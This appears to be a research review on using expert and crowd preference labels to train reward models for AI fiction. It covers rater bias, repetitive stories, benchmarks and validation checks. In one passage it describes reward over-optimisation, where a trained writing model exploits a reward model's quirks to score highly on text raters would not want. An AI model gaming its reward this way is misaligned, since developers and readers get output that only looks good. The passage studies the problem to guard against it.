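The writers' agreement on novelty has a kappa of 0.78, but this version of kappa assumes that guessing would give 50% agreement. If every writer marked 7% of expressions as novel at random, any two would agree 87% of the time, mostly by leaving the same expressions unmarked. Against that baseline, the same agreement gives a kappa of only about 0.15. The researchers chose their version because the usual one can be misleading when one answer is rare. Still, a developer shouldn't rely on one writer's opinion that a phrase is original.

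### What experts and crowds chose

Saakyan and colleagues also tested whether novelty helps predict which of two texts people prefer. They used GPT-5 to mark the novel and out-of-place expressions in each text, then compared the number of each kind per word with people's choices.

| | Expert choices | Crowd choices |
|---|---|---|
| Texts compared | A trained writer's imitation of a famous author and a model's imitation | Two models' answers to a user's prompt |
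| Number of comparisons | 450 | 450 |
| Effect of more novel expressions | Odds multiplied by 1.88 | Odds multiplied by 1.24, a marginal result |
| Effect of more out-of-place expressions | No clear effect | Odds multiplied by 0.77 |

If this pattern is real, crowd raters penalise failed risks more reliably than they reward successful ones. A language model trained on their labels would do best by taking few risks, so training would favour stock phrases even if none of the raters liked them.

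The comparison cannot establish this, because the two sets contain different kinds of pairs. Every expert pair included a human text, while the crowd's votes, which came from LMArena, were only between models. The writers had found human expressions more creative than the models', so GPT-5's novelty score may have helped to identify the human text, which experts could have preferred for other reasons. The gap between 1.88 and 1.24 could also be due to chance. Based on the published margins of error, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in seven even if novelty had the same effect in both groups.

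GPT-5 was also bad at finding out-of-place expressions. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement with the writers' markings, it scored 13.5 for these and about 41 for novel expressions. The experts may well have cared about out-of-place expressions that GPT-5 missed. A fair test would give both groups the same pairs and have writers mark the expressions.

### How often models repeat themselves

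Repetition across stories is easy to measure, whatever raters think of individual phrases. For *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the opening of a very short story by Franz Kafka, in which a lost man asks a policeman for directions. Kafka's policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. In 50 of GPT-4's 100 continuations, the policeman tells him to take the second left. In another 18 he tells him to take the second right, and 16 continuations mention a bakery. Each of these is a reasonable way to continue the story on its own.

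Xu and colleagues then examined 100 stories and found that plot elements in the models' stories often recurred when GPT-4 or LLaMA-3 continued the same opening, while those in human stories rarely did. They compared the stories only with continuations written by models, so the test would miss plots that human writers copy from one another.

The repetition is more extreme when the prompt leaves the subject open. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 stories from small versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and OLMo, using five prompts such as "Write a story". They found that 88.3% of the stories contained at least one of 11 words, all names, jobs or places. The table shows the five most common of these words.

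| Word | Share of AI stories | Uses per million words, AI stories | Uses per million words, recent novels | Uses per million words, stories in OLMo 3's later training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lighthouse | 51.2% | 3,005 | 5.5 | 10.1 |
| keeper | 48.1% | 1,495 | 7.2 | 10.0 |
| Elias | 26.5% | 2,428 | 2.7 | 52.7 |
| Mara | 16.7% | 5,200 | 3.9 | 21.7 |
| Elara | 13.1% | 1,221 | 0.0 | 108 |

More than half of Claude's stories had the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". A prompt that specifies the subject would prevent some of this repetition, but names recur with more specific prompts too. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) generated 44,782 stories in four languages with 20 models. With ordinary prompting, two characters picked at random from a model's stories had the same name 7.3% of the time.

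Whole sentences can recur as well. Zhang and colleagues show three stories that a model wrote from the opening "Without a goodbye". In all three, Elara vanishes and her side of the bed is cold. *CriticaLLM* (2026), a paper on running role-playing games with language models, had each model write 200 plots and found an average similarity above 0.7, where 1 is the maximum. Some similarity was unavoidable because the prompt fixed the theme and main characters, and the paper gives no human figure for comparison.

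### Raters and other causes

Zhang and colleagues attribute much of this narrowing to raters' typicality bias, but their results suggest that a lot of it happens before preference training. They measured the variety of poems from a large open model at each stage of its training. The score was 45.4% for the base model and 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers and nobody compares texts. It fell to 10.8% after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model directly on preference pairs. Each stage removed roughly half of the remaining variety.

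Nik Khah and Bahreini found an even earlier change in short stories from two smaller models. Measured with an unrelated model, the stories were 9.2% and 24.9% less surprising than the base models' stories after supervised fine-tuning, and 7.0% and 24.0% less surprising after DPO. Preference training therefore had not made the stories any more predictable to the unrelated model. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can increase or reduce variety, depending on the model and the data, so the choice of example answers may matter as much as the choice of raters.

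The training text alone doesn't explain the lighthouses. Hamilton and Mimno searched the public training data for OLMo 3 and found at least one of the 11 words in only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories used after the base model was complete. The share was 3.0% in supervised fine-tuning, 8.0% in DPO and 10.9% in the final stage of reinforcement learning. For DPO, they counted only the preferred text in each pair. Counting the rejected texts too would show whether the labels favoured lighthouses or both texts were equally likely to contain one.

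A simple version of the typicality argument doesn't explain Elias either, because he is rare in ordinary writing and a preference for what is common there should work against him. But preference training usually starts from a supervised fine-tuned model, which may already lean slightly towards lighthouses. An uncommon subject can still become dominant if it is more common than each of the alternatives. Suppose the model writes about lighthouses 3% of the time and about 97 other subjects 1% of the time each. An exponent of 3 would raise the lighthouse's share to 22%, and an exponent of 5 would raise it to 71%.

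Many of the other stories in the training data contain copyrighted characters or adult material, and Hamilton and Mimno also suggest that learning to avoid both may lead a model to fall back on whatever looks safe. They haven't tested this.

Raters' bias probably contributes to the repetition, but better raters alone are unlikely to fix it. A developer can estimate how much they might help by generating a few hundred stories after each training stage and measuring their variety. If most of the loss comes before preference training, the money for expert raters may be better spent on paying writers for varied example stories.

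### Judging stories in sets

The most direct way to show raters repetition is to give them several stories that one model wrote for the same prompt. The chance that at least two of the stories share a habit depends on the size of the set, as this table shows, assuming that each story has the habit independently.

| How common the habit is | Pair | Set of 8 | Set of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 50% of stories, like the second left | 25% | 96% | Almost 100% |
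| In 16% of stories, like the bakery | 3% | 37% | 85% |
| In 5% of stories | 0.3% | 6% | 26% |

Eight stories are enough to reveal the worst repetition. A rater might first choose the best story, then mark any that reuse a plot, image or phrase from another in the set. The order of the stories should vary between raters, because a repeated character name such as Elias will seem fresher in the first story than in the third. The instructions should exclude repetition that the prompt or genre requires, such as happy endings in romances.

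Spotting repetition may not require experts. Zhang and colleagues recruited 30 people through Prolific for each kind of text and asked them to rate how similar two outputs were. Agreement was high for stories (0.87) and jokes (0.86) but moderate for poems (0.54). A developer could use lay raters to look for repetition and save expert writers' time for judging quality.

The main drawback is the reading time. Eight stories of 400 words take about 13 minutes to read, which costs roughly $17 at $75 an hour, and raters may lose concentration by the end. The labels are also harder to use, because a reward model that scores one story at a time can't learn that a story is repetitive. The same story would be acceptable if the writing model had produced it only once. The developer has to train a reward model on whole sets, or score each story separately and subtract a penalty when it resembles others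 in the same batch.

### Showing raters a model's habits

A cheaper option is to keep showing pairs but give raters a short list of the model's most common names, settings, plots and openings, with the frequency of each. A list of the faults that writers marked when editing AI prose isn't enough, because most of those faults are visible within a single paragraph. The developer needs to compile a separate list for each model from a large sample of its stories. In Hamilton and Mimno's sample, the name Elias came mostly from Gemini, Mara from GPT and Elara from OLMo.

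Raters who are given a list of familiar phrases and plots may start searching for items on it. They could prefer a dull story about a bus station to a good one about a lighthouse just because lighthouses are on the list. Raters who are writers may also recognise the list as a description of AI prose and go back to guessing whether a person or an AI wrote each story. A developer can measure how much the list changes raters' judgement by giving it to a random half of them. The other half's labels still record which story is better when read alone.

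Labels based on a list could also teach a model to avoid only the listed items. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues banned the most common names in their prompts, the models repeatedly used other names instead, and the share of names that appear in official name records fell by more than half. Their experiment changed the prompt, not the training, but a reward model could easily learn to penalise only what is listed, so the list needs regular updates.

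Keeping track of what a model has already written worked much better. In the most effective approach, the model writes a story with blanks for the names and suggests several sets of names to fill them. A program then favours sets whose names have appeared less often so far. This cut the chance of a shared name from 7.3% to 0.4% and kept the share of real names close to normal, but it required extra calls to the model. The method doesn't address repeated plots, which are harder to leave blank.

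### Rewarding variety

A developer can also build variety into the training. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods that select answers that are both good and rare, give unusual answers more weight, or reward novelty and surprise alongside usefulness. For fiction, a developer could generate 20 stories for a prompt, have writers reject the weak ones, and then prefer the least typical of the rest. The order matters because choosing for rarity first would fill the training data with incoherent stories, most of which the writers would have to throw away.

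Developers could also remove typicality bias from the labels the way they correct for length, by estimating α and setting it to zero. *BA-DPO* (2026) uses a modified form of DPO to remove biases that annotators share. It eliminated most of the effect in tests on length and formatting, but the researchers didn't test it on predictability. Removing the preference for predictability would be riskier, because a coherent story is usually easier to predict than an incoherent one. The correction should use an α estimated from equally good stories, or it will also remove part of the preference for coherence.

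Using another model to reward creativity requires similar care. Nik Khah and Bahreini found little sign that training made judge models favor predictable stories. But one trained judge picked a randomly shuffled copy of a story over the original in 87% of pairs when asked which was "more creative", though it picked the original in 88% when asked which was "better". Including a few scrambled stories in the test pairs would reveal this problem before the judge's scores were used in training.

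Prompting can recover some variety without retraining. Zhang and colleagues asked a model for five answers with their probabilities instead of just one. In creative writing, this raised measured variety to between 1.6 and 2.1 times its usual level. People also rated pairs of stories as less alike, with the average rising from 2.74 to 3.06 on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the method did about as well as simply asking for many answers, at least on questions with many possible answers, so the probabilities may not be the important part. Either prompt could still help a developer who is collecting preference pairs. Two stories from the same ordinary prompt may both be about a character named Elias, and raters can only reward an unusual story if the model writes one.

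## What expert labels change in the reward model

When Chakrabarty and Dhillon compared trained writers with lay judges, the experts chose the human passage over prompted AI text in 82.7% of pairs, while the lay judges chose it in 44.0%. The Bradley–Terry formula converts a share of choices into a lead in score:

lead = ln(share / (1 − share))

The experts' share gives log-odds of ln(0.827 / 0.173), or +1.56, and the lay share gives ln(0.440 / 0.560), or −0.24. A reward model trained on the experts' labels would therefore score the human kind of passage higher, and one trained on the lay labels would score the AI kind higher. For the fine-tuned model's texts, both groups preferred the same kind of passage.

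| AI text in the pair | Human text's lead, expert labels | Human text's lead, lay labels |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted | +1.56 | −0.24 |
| Fine-tuned on the author's books | −0.50 | −0.80 |

These leads are exaggerated because each percentage is a share of pairs decided by majority vote. A single expert chose the human text over prompted AI text about 73% of the time and a single lay reader about 43% of the time, which gives leads of roughly +1.0 and −0.3, still opposite in sign. With β at 0.1, the experts' lead would multiply the odds of a human-style passage by about 22,000, and the lay readers' lead would divide them by about 20.

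This calculation assumes that a reward model can learn what each group liked. But the model is trained only on the texts and the labels, and it may not learn which features the experts responded to.

### Training on Reddit votes

Researchers at Stanford University built *LitBench* from stories posted on r/WritingPrompts, treating the story with more upvotes as the preferred one. Older stories have had more time to collect votes, so they used a pair only if the more popular story was also the newer one. Both stories needed at least 10 upvotes, and their totals had to differ by at least 25%. After balancing story lengths, they had 43,827 training pairs from before 2023 and 2,480 later pairs for testing.

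The controls improved accuracy more than extra data did. The researchers also trained small reward models on less filtered collections of 395,000 and 1.03 million pairs. Accuracy levelled off at 65% without the timing rule and at 70% without length balancing, and the model trained on unbalanced lengths usually chose the longer story.

The best reward model, built on a small version of Meta's Llama, picked the more popular story in 78% of test pairs. Among models not trained on the forum's votes, a Llama of about the same size scored 58%, and the best judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 73%. Training on the votes therefore made a small model better at predicting this forum's preferences than a much stronger general model.

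To identify that taste, the researchers used a program to look for recurring differences between winning and losing stories. Stories tended to win if they showed the main character's inner thoughts, referred to their own storytelling or had witty dialogue. Sustained first-person narration counted most heavily against a story. The lighthouse logbook, which is in the keeper's voice throughout, might therefore be at a disadvantage. These differences alone predicted 61.2% of the choices, so they explain only part of what voters liked. The preprint of *LitBench* also warns that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged.

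### Training on experts' edits

In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty and colleagues trained their writing quality reward models on the LAMP edits, in which writers with MFA training corrected paragraphs written by language models. The training set had 1,000 edited paragraphs, less than a fortieth of the number of pairs in *LitBench*. The researchers trained their best model on both the before-and-after comparisons and the editors' scores.

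They tested it on their Writing Quality Benchmark, which has five sets of pairs. Four have expert labels, and the fifth uses votes from LMArena. The *LitBench* researchers later ran their own model on the same benchmark, so the table includes both a model trained on experts' edits and one trained on crowd votes. Pangram is the AI-text detector, and o3 had no special training for this task.

| Test pairs | Trained on expert edits | Trained on Reddit votes | Pangram | o3 |
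|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human and AI passages | 99.8% | 50.2% | 100.0% | 67.7% |
| *New Yorker* and AI stories | 80.6% | 47.2% | 72.6% | 85.4% |
| AI drafts and edited versions | 72.6% | 47.8% | 56.5% | 41.4% |
| Famous authors and trained writers' imitations | 67.3% | 66.8% | 47.3% | 67.5% |
| LMArena votes | 51.0% | 53.8% | 48.4% | 59.6% |
| Average of the five sets | 74.3% | 53.1% | 65.0% | 64.3% |

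The 74.3% average makes the expert-trained model look better than it is. Pangram gets every pair in the first set right without judging quality, so that set only tests whether a model can recognise AI text. Without that set, the expert-trained model averages 67.9% and o3 63.5%, a much smaller difference. The expert-trained model had evidently learned more than how to spot AI text, though, because it was right 67.3% of the time when people had written both passages, while Pangram was no better than chance.

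Other existing judges did badly. Skywork, a reward model that scores 93% on a standard test of general answers, averaged 60.5%. GPT-4o averaged 40.9% and picked the human passage in only 7.5% of the first set. Showing it five examples raised its average to 54.3%. A developer who used GPT-4o as a cheap substitute for expert raters would therefore have trained a model towards the prose the experts were trying to correct.

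In the first two columns, the Reddit-trained model was near chance on three of the expert-labelled sets but matched the expert-trained model on the fourth, where people wrote both passages. Its training data contained only stories by people, so it may have failed on the other three because it had never seen AI prose, rather than because Reddit voters and experts have different taste.

The model trained on experts' edits also had almost no success predicting LMArena votes. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that those votes are broader and noisier than expert judgments, and no other system in the table predicted them well either. Developers who want to please ordinary users should not assume that expert labels will achieve this.

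### How well general reward models match trained evaluators

*Beyond Correctness* describes *WritingPreferenceBench*, a dataset for testing whether existing reward models can judge writing when neither text has obvious errors. It has 1,200 English pairs and 600 Chinese pairs. Twenty language models wrote the texts, and an automated filter discarded about 15% of them for serious grammatical mistakes, factual inconsistencies or ignoring the prompt.

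The 11 evaluators came from a professional annotation service. They did not have to be writers, but to be selected they had to critique sample texts, justify their opinions and show knowledge of several genres. Each then completed eight hours of training, which included 50 practice examples, group discussion of disagreements and a final check of how well they agreed. They scored texts from 0 to 3, where 3 meant creative enough to publish and 2 meant competent but predictable. A pair entered the dataset only if at least two of three evaluators favoured the same text and the scores differed by at least one point.

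This procedure should produce clear labels, but it also trains evaluators to apply a particular standard. Evaluators who have learned to mark down predictable writing will agree about it more often, so their agreement doesn't show that they would have cared about it before the training.

Four standard reward models, which return only a number for each text, averaged 52.7% accuracy. One of them was built for mathematics, so its poor result is unsurprising. Two of the four have identical English results in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error. Dropping one of these two sets raises the average only to 53.5%.

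The best reward model, which wrote out its reasoning before choosing, matched the evaluators in 81.8% of English pairs and 73.3% of Chinese ones. *Beyond Correctness* suggests that judging style may require such reasoning. But something else about the model must explain much of its success, because two related models that reason first scored only between 50% and 63%, and in *LitBench*, training a model to reason before choosing lowered its accuracy to 72%.

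Length could explain part of this result. The researchers describe the pairs as matched for length, but they removed only large differences. The preferred English texts averaged 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. The medians are closer, at about 962 and 792, so some very long preferred texts account for much of the gap between the averages. A reward model that scores longer texts higher would have an advantage on those pairs.

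Accuracy varied widely by genre, as these English results show.

| Genre | Lowest standard model | Highest standard model | Best reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 33.9% | 62.9% | 89.6% |
| Poetry | 36.0% | 72.0% | 92.0% |
| Scripts | 21.7% | 78.3% | 85.9% |
| Humour | 52.2% | 64.9% | 72.9% |
| Role-playing | 41.4% | 51.7% | 65.5% |
| Functional documents, such as CVs | 48.0% | 65.2% | 79.3% |

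Some of this variation is probably chance. On Chinese poetry, the standard models scored from 18.2% to 81.8%, but those percentages are consistent with 2 and 9 correct answers out of 11. A model guessing at random would score at least that far from 50% about 7% of the time. Fiction covers 15 categories, so its results should be steadier. The reward model that scored 33.9% on fiction usually chose the story the evaluators had rejected.

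Newer general models have not solved the problem. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested eight configurations of models such as GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 526 of these pairs. Accuracy ranged from 51% to 64%, and giving the models a rubric left the average almost unchanged, at about 58%. Swapping the order of the texts changed GPT-5.2's choice on 46% of pairs and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's on 62%. Kimi-K2.6 changed its choice on only 10.6%, but its accuracy was just 56%.

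None of these models had trained on the evaluators' labels. The tests therefore show that general training leaves room for expert labels to improve the models, but not how much those labels would improve them.

### Training on screenwriters' choices

For *Rewarding Creativity*, a paper by researchers at Alibaba, professional screenwriters labelled more than 4,000 pairs of story continuations for training and another 500 for testing. Each pair came with character profiles, the plot so far and an outline of what should happen next. The screenwriters judged the continuations on criteria such as dialogue, pacing and whether the characters behaved consistently.

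The training labels recorded only which continuation was better, so the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to explain each choice. They showed it every pair in both orders and kept an explanation only if Gemini chose the same continuation as the screenwriter both times. About 1,400 pairs passed this check. The researchers first trained the reward model to imitate these explanations, then used reinforcement learning on the remaining pairs, rewarding the model whenever it chose the continuation the screenwriter preferred.

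| Judge | Agreement with screenwriters on the 500 test pairs |
|---|---|
| Reward model that explains its choice | 68.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.0% |
| Standard reward model of the same size | 54.1% |

The 68.3% is encouraging, but it can't be attributed to the screenwriters' labels alone, because the second stage also used pairs labelled by several language models. The researchers kept only the pairs on which all the models agreed. An appendix describes the preference data for both reward models as machine-annotated, though it also mentions human judgments. The paper doesn't compare its reward model with one trained without the screenwriters' labels.

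The standard reward model's 54.1% suggests that models of this kind learn little from these pairs, so paying for expert labels may bring little benefit until the developer changes how the model uses them.

### Whether the stories get better

A reward model that predicts labels well can still be a poor guide for training a language model to write. Accuracy tests usually use existing pairs of texts, whereas training leads the language model to produce new texts that score highly. People therefore need to compare the texts the trained model produces.

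Chakrabarty and colleagues used their reward model to select revisions, without training a language model on its reward. They began with 100 drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy by GPT-4o and Llama. A model trained to imitate the LAMP editors wrote 20 revisions of each draft, and the reward model scored them all. The researchers discarded revisions that scored below the draft, then kept the highest-scoring one and another chosen at random.

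Nine writers, recruited through the mailing lists of leading American MFA programmes, ranked each draft and its two revisions, with three writers judging each set. Revisions chosen by the reward model averaged a rank of 1.58, where 1 is best, compared with 2.09 for random revisions and 2.26 for drafts. Both revisions came from the same editing model, so the difference between them measures what the reward model added. That difference was about three times the one between the random revisions and the drafts.

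The writers agreed with the reward model's preferences 66% of the time overall, and 72.2% of the time when its scores differed by more than a point. An individual writer's agreement with the model rose from 55% when the gap was half a point or less to 80% when it was over three points. However, the writers and the LAMP editors had similar training, so this result doesn't show that novelists without MFAs, or ordinary readers, would have made the same choices.

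*LitBench* reports a similar test of its crowd-trained reward model. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the reward model picked the best and worst for each prompt. Forty-six crowdworkers then compared the pairs, with 10 to 13 judging each one, and chose the reward model's top-ranked story 56.4% of the time. The *LitBench* preprint reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rankings did no better than chance in this test.

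The drop from 78% to 56.4% is large, especially since the best and worst of 64 stories should be easy to tell apart. Some of the drop comes from the method, since an upvote total combines many readers' opinions while each crowdworker's choice is a single noisy vote. Stories by the same model may also differ less than stories by strangers on Reddit. Even so, a developer can't assume that a reward model with 78% accuracy on human stories will be nearly as useful for choosing between AI stories.

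Of the projects that used expert labels, only *Rewarding Creativity* trained a story generator with the resulting reward. The generator wrote a batch of stories for each prompt. The reward model compared the stories with one story from the batch, giving +1 to those it preferred and −1 to the others. Annotators then compared the trained generator's stories with those of other systems on 300 new prompts.

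| Compared with | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same generator before reinforcement learning | 72.4% | 10.1% | 17.5% |
| A generator trained with the standard reward model | 66.8% | 12.3% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1% | 15.5% | 25.4% |

The researchers also compared two generators trained with the same method but different reward models, and the one guided by the explaining reward model won 62.7% of the time. This is good evidence that a more accurate reward model can lead to stories people prefer. It doesn't isolate the effect of expert labels, because both reward models learned from the same preference data. The paper also doesn't describe the judges of these stories as screenwriters, so it's unclear whose preferences the result reflects.

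AI feedback, like expert labels, can improve generated text. In *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models*, Wei, Lu and colleagues (2025) used two kinds of AI-generated reward to train a small model to write Chinese greetings. Both improved the greetings, and a language model judging by written principles worked better than a reward model trained on AI-selected preferences. A greeting is far simpler than a story, but a project that pays for experts should still include AI labels as a comparison.

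### Separating expert taste from cleaner labels

None of these projects trained one reward model on expert labels and another on lay labels for the same pairs. *LitBench* and the writing quality reward models differ in their raters, but also in their texts, the form of their labels and the type of model. Chakrabarty and Dhillon's 240 pairs have both kinds of label, but that is too few to train a reliable reward model, and each pair includes a human-written text.

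A direct experiment would work like this:

1. Generate 3,600 pairs of stories with current language models, covering several genres and with similar lengths in each pair.
2. Have three trained writers and three lay readers judge every pair, with the same instructions, time and pay per hour.
3. Train two copies of the same reward model on 3,000 pairs, one with the writers' labels and the other with the lay readers' labels.
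4. Test both copies on the other 600 pairs, using labels from new writers and new lay readers.
5. Train two copies of the same language model, one with each reward, and stop both at the same distance from the starting model.
6. Have new panels of writers and lay readers compare the stories without knowing which model wrote them.

At the $7.50 per judgement that Chakrabarty and Dhillon paid their experts, the writers' labels for all 3,600 pairs would cost $81,000.

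The fourth step could have two quite different outcomes, shown here with invented figures.

| Reward model trained on | If tastes differ: new writers' labels | If tastes differ: new lay labels | If experts are just less noisy: new writers' labels | If experts are just less noisy: new lay labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writers' labels | 70% | 54% | 70% | 64% |
| Lay readers' labels | 53% | 63% | 62% | 59% |

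In the first case, each reward model best predicts the preferences of the group it learned from, and the developer has to decide whose taste to serve. In the second, the model trained on the writers' labels better predicts both groups' preferences. That could happen if both groups liked much the same stories but lay readers chose less carefully. Collecting labels from more lay readers might then work as well as hiring experts, and could be cheaper.

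### Small panels, narrow taste and over-optimisation

Expert datasets are usually small, which makes results sensitive to technical choices. Chakrabarty and colleagues trained several versions of their reward model on the same 1,000 edited paragraphs. The version trained only to choose between paragraphs scored 54.2% on the *New Yorker* and AI stories, while the version also trained to predict scores reached 80.6%. A developer who tried only the first version might have concluded that training on the experts' edits does not help a model judge whole stories.

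When a panel has few writers, one person's dislike can also have a large effect on the trained model. Suppose five writers each label a fifth of the pairs, and one of them always rejects stories in the present tense. If the other four choose such stories half the time, present-tense stories will win 40% of their comparisons, which gives them a score of −0.41 relative to the rest. With β at 0.1, training would divide the odds of a present-tense story by about 57. With 20 writers, the same person's dislike would reduce the win rate only to 47.5% and divide the odds by about 2.7.

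Adding writers helps less if they all share the dislike. Using reputation instead of collecting more judgments brings in another kind of narrow taste. Chakrabarty and colleagues later retrained their reward model with 100 paragraphs by five award-winning authors, which they scored 10 each, and 80 by MFA students published in prestigious magazines, which they scored 7.5 each. The new model gave work by 50 award-winning authors a median score of 8.9, while language models that wrote from short prompts had medians between 4.8 and 6.6. Most of the 50 authors were new to the reward model, so it had learned something that applied beyond its training examples. But the researchers had labeled prize-winning prose as perfect, so the model's scores can't be independent evidence that such prose is perfect.

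Over-optimisation is a danger even with a broad panel. It happens when a language model produces text that the reward model scores highly but the raters would not have liked. An editor might improve a lighthouse story by cutting a sentence that explains the second cup. A reward model trained on many such edits could learn that less explanation is always better, and a language model trained on its scores might cut every clue that the keeper had a wife.

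Choosing the best of several texts limits this risk, because picking the best of 20 independently written versions makes any particular text at most 20 times as likely to appear. Reinforcement learning can increase a text's probability by much more when β is small. The writing quality reward model's success at choosing among 20 revisions therefore doesn't guarantee that it would be safe to train on.

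A developer can look for over-optimisation by saving copies of the language model throughout training and asking writers to compare each copy's stories with those of the starting model. If the stories win 58% of comparisons early on, 66% later and 61% at the end, while the reward keeps rising, the middle copy is the one to keep. The writers should also see some stories in sets, because a reward model trained on pairs of stories judged by experts can still have a typicality bias and encourage repetition across stories.

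### Checking the reward model on new people and genres

Published results can't replace a developer's own checks. According to *LitBench*, two public tests of generated writing, EQ-Bench Creative Writing and WritingBench, rest on the assumption that language models are reliable judges without being trained for the task. Such judges may rank writing higher for habits that experts dislike.

Companies also have an interest in some of the results. ByteDance researchers produced *Beyond Correctness*, and the best untrained judge of its English pairs was the company's Doubao-1.5-Pro, at 68.7%. Doubao had also written some of the texts, but several other ByteDance models did poorly, so there is no clear sign of favouritism. Alibaba's researchers reported that a story generator based on their company's Qwen model beat Google's Gemini. A leaderboard judged by professional writers would not rely on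 AI judges, but if a company that sells expert labels ran it, it would benefit from finding that expertise matters.

The first check is to test the reward model on labels from experts who contributed none of its training data. Splitting the data by pair isn't enough, because the same experts' habits will appear in both the training and test sets. With 20 experts, the developer could train on labels from 15 and test on labels from the other five, who would preferably include an editor or a genre novelist from outside the usual programmes.

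A reward model's accuracy should be compared with the highest accuracy that disagreement among experts allows. Suppose two experts agree on 70% of pairs, about the rate for the prompted texts in Chakrabarty and Dhillon's comparison. A model that always knew which text most experts preferred would match a single expert between 70% and 82% of the time, depending on how the disagreement was spread across pairs. An accuracy of 68% could therefore be close to the maximum or well below it. Having several experts judge each test pair narrows that range.

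The second check is to leave a whole genre, such as poetry or comedy, out of training and then test the reward model on it. A test on 200 pairs has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, which is small enough to tell a score of 65% from chance, but a test on 11 pairs would be almost meaningless. If the reward model does much worse on the missing genre, it has probably learned rules that apply only to the genres in its training data, and the developer should not use it to train a general writing model.

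In the third check, a lay panel compares stories from the starting model with stories from the model trained on the experts' reward, and says only which they enjoyed more. If lay readers choose the new stories 55% of the time and experts choose them 65%, training on the experts' labels has improved the stories for both groups. If lay readers choose them only 40% of the time, the developer can mix in a lay reward or offer the expert-trained model only to users who want that kind of fiction.
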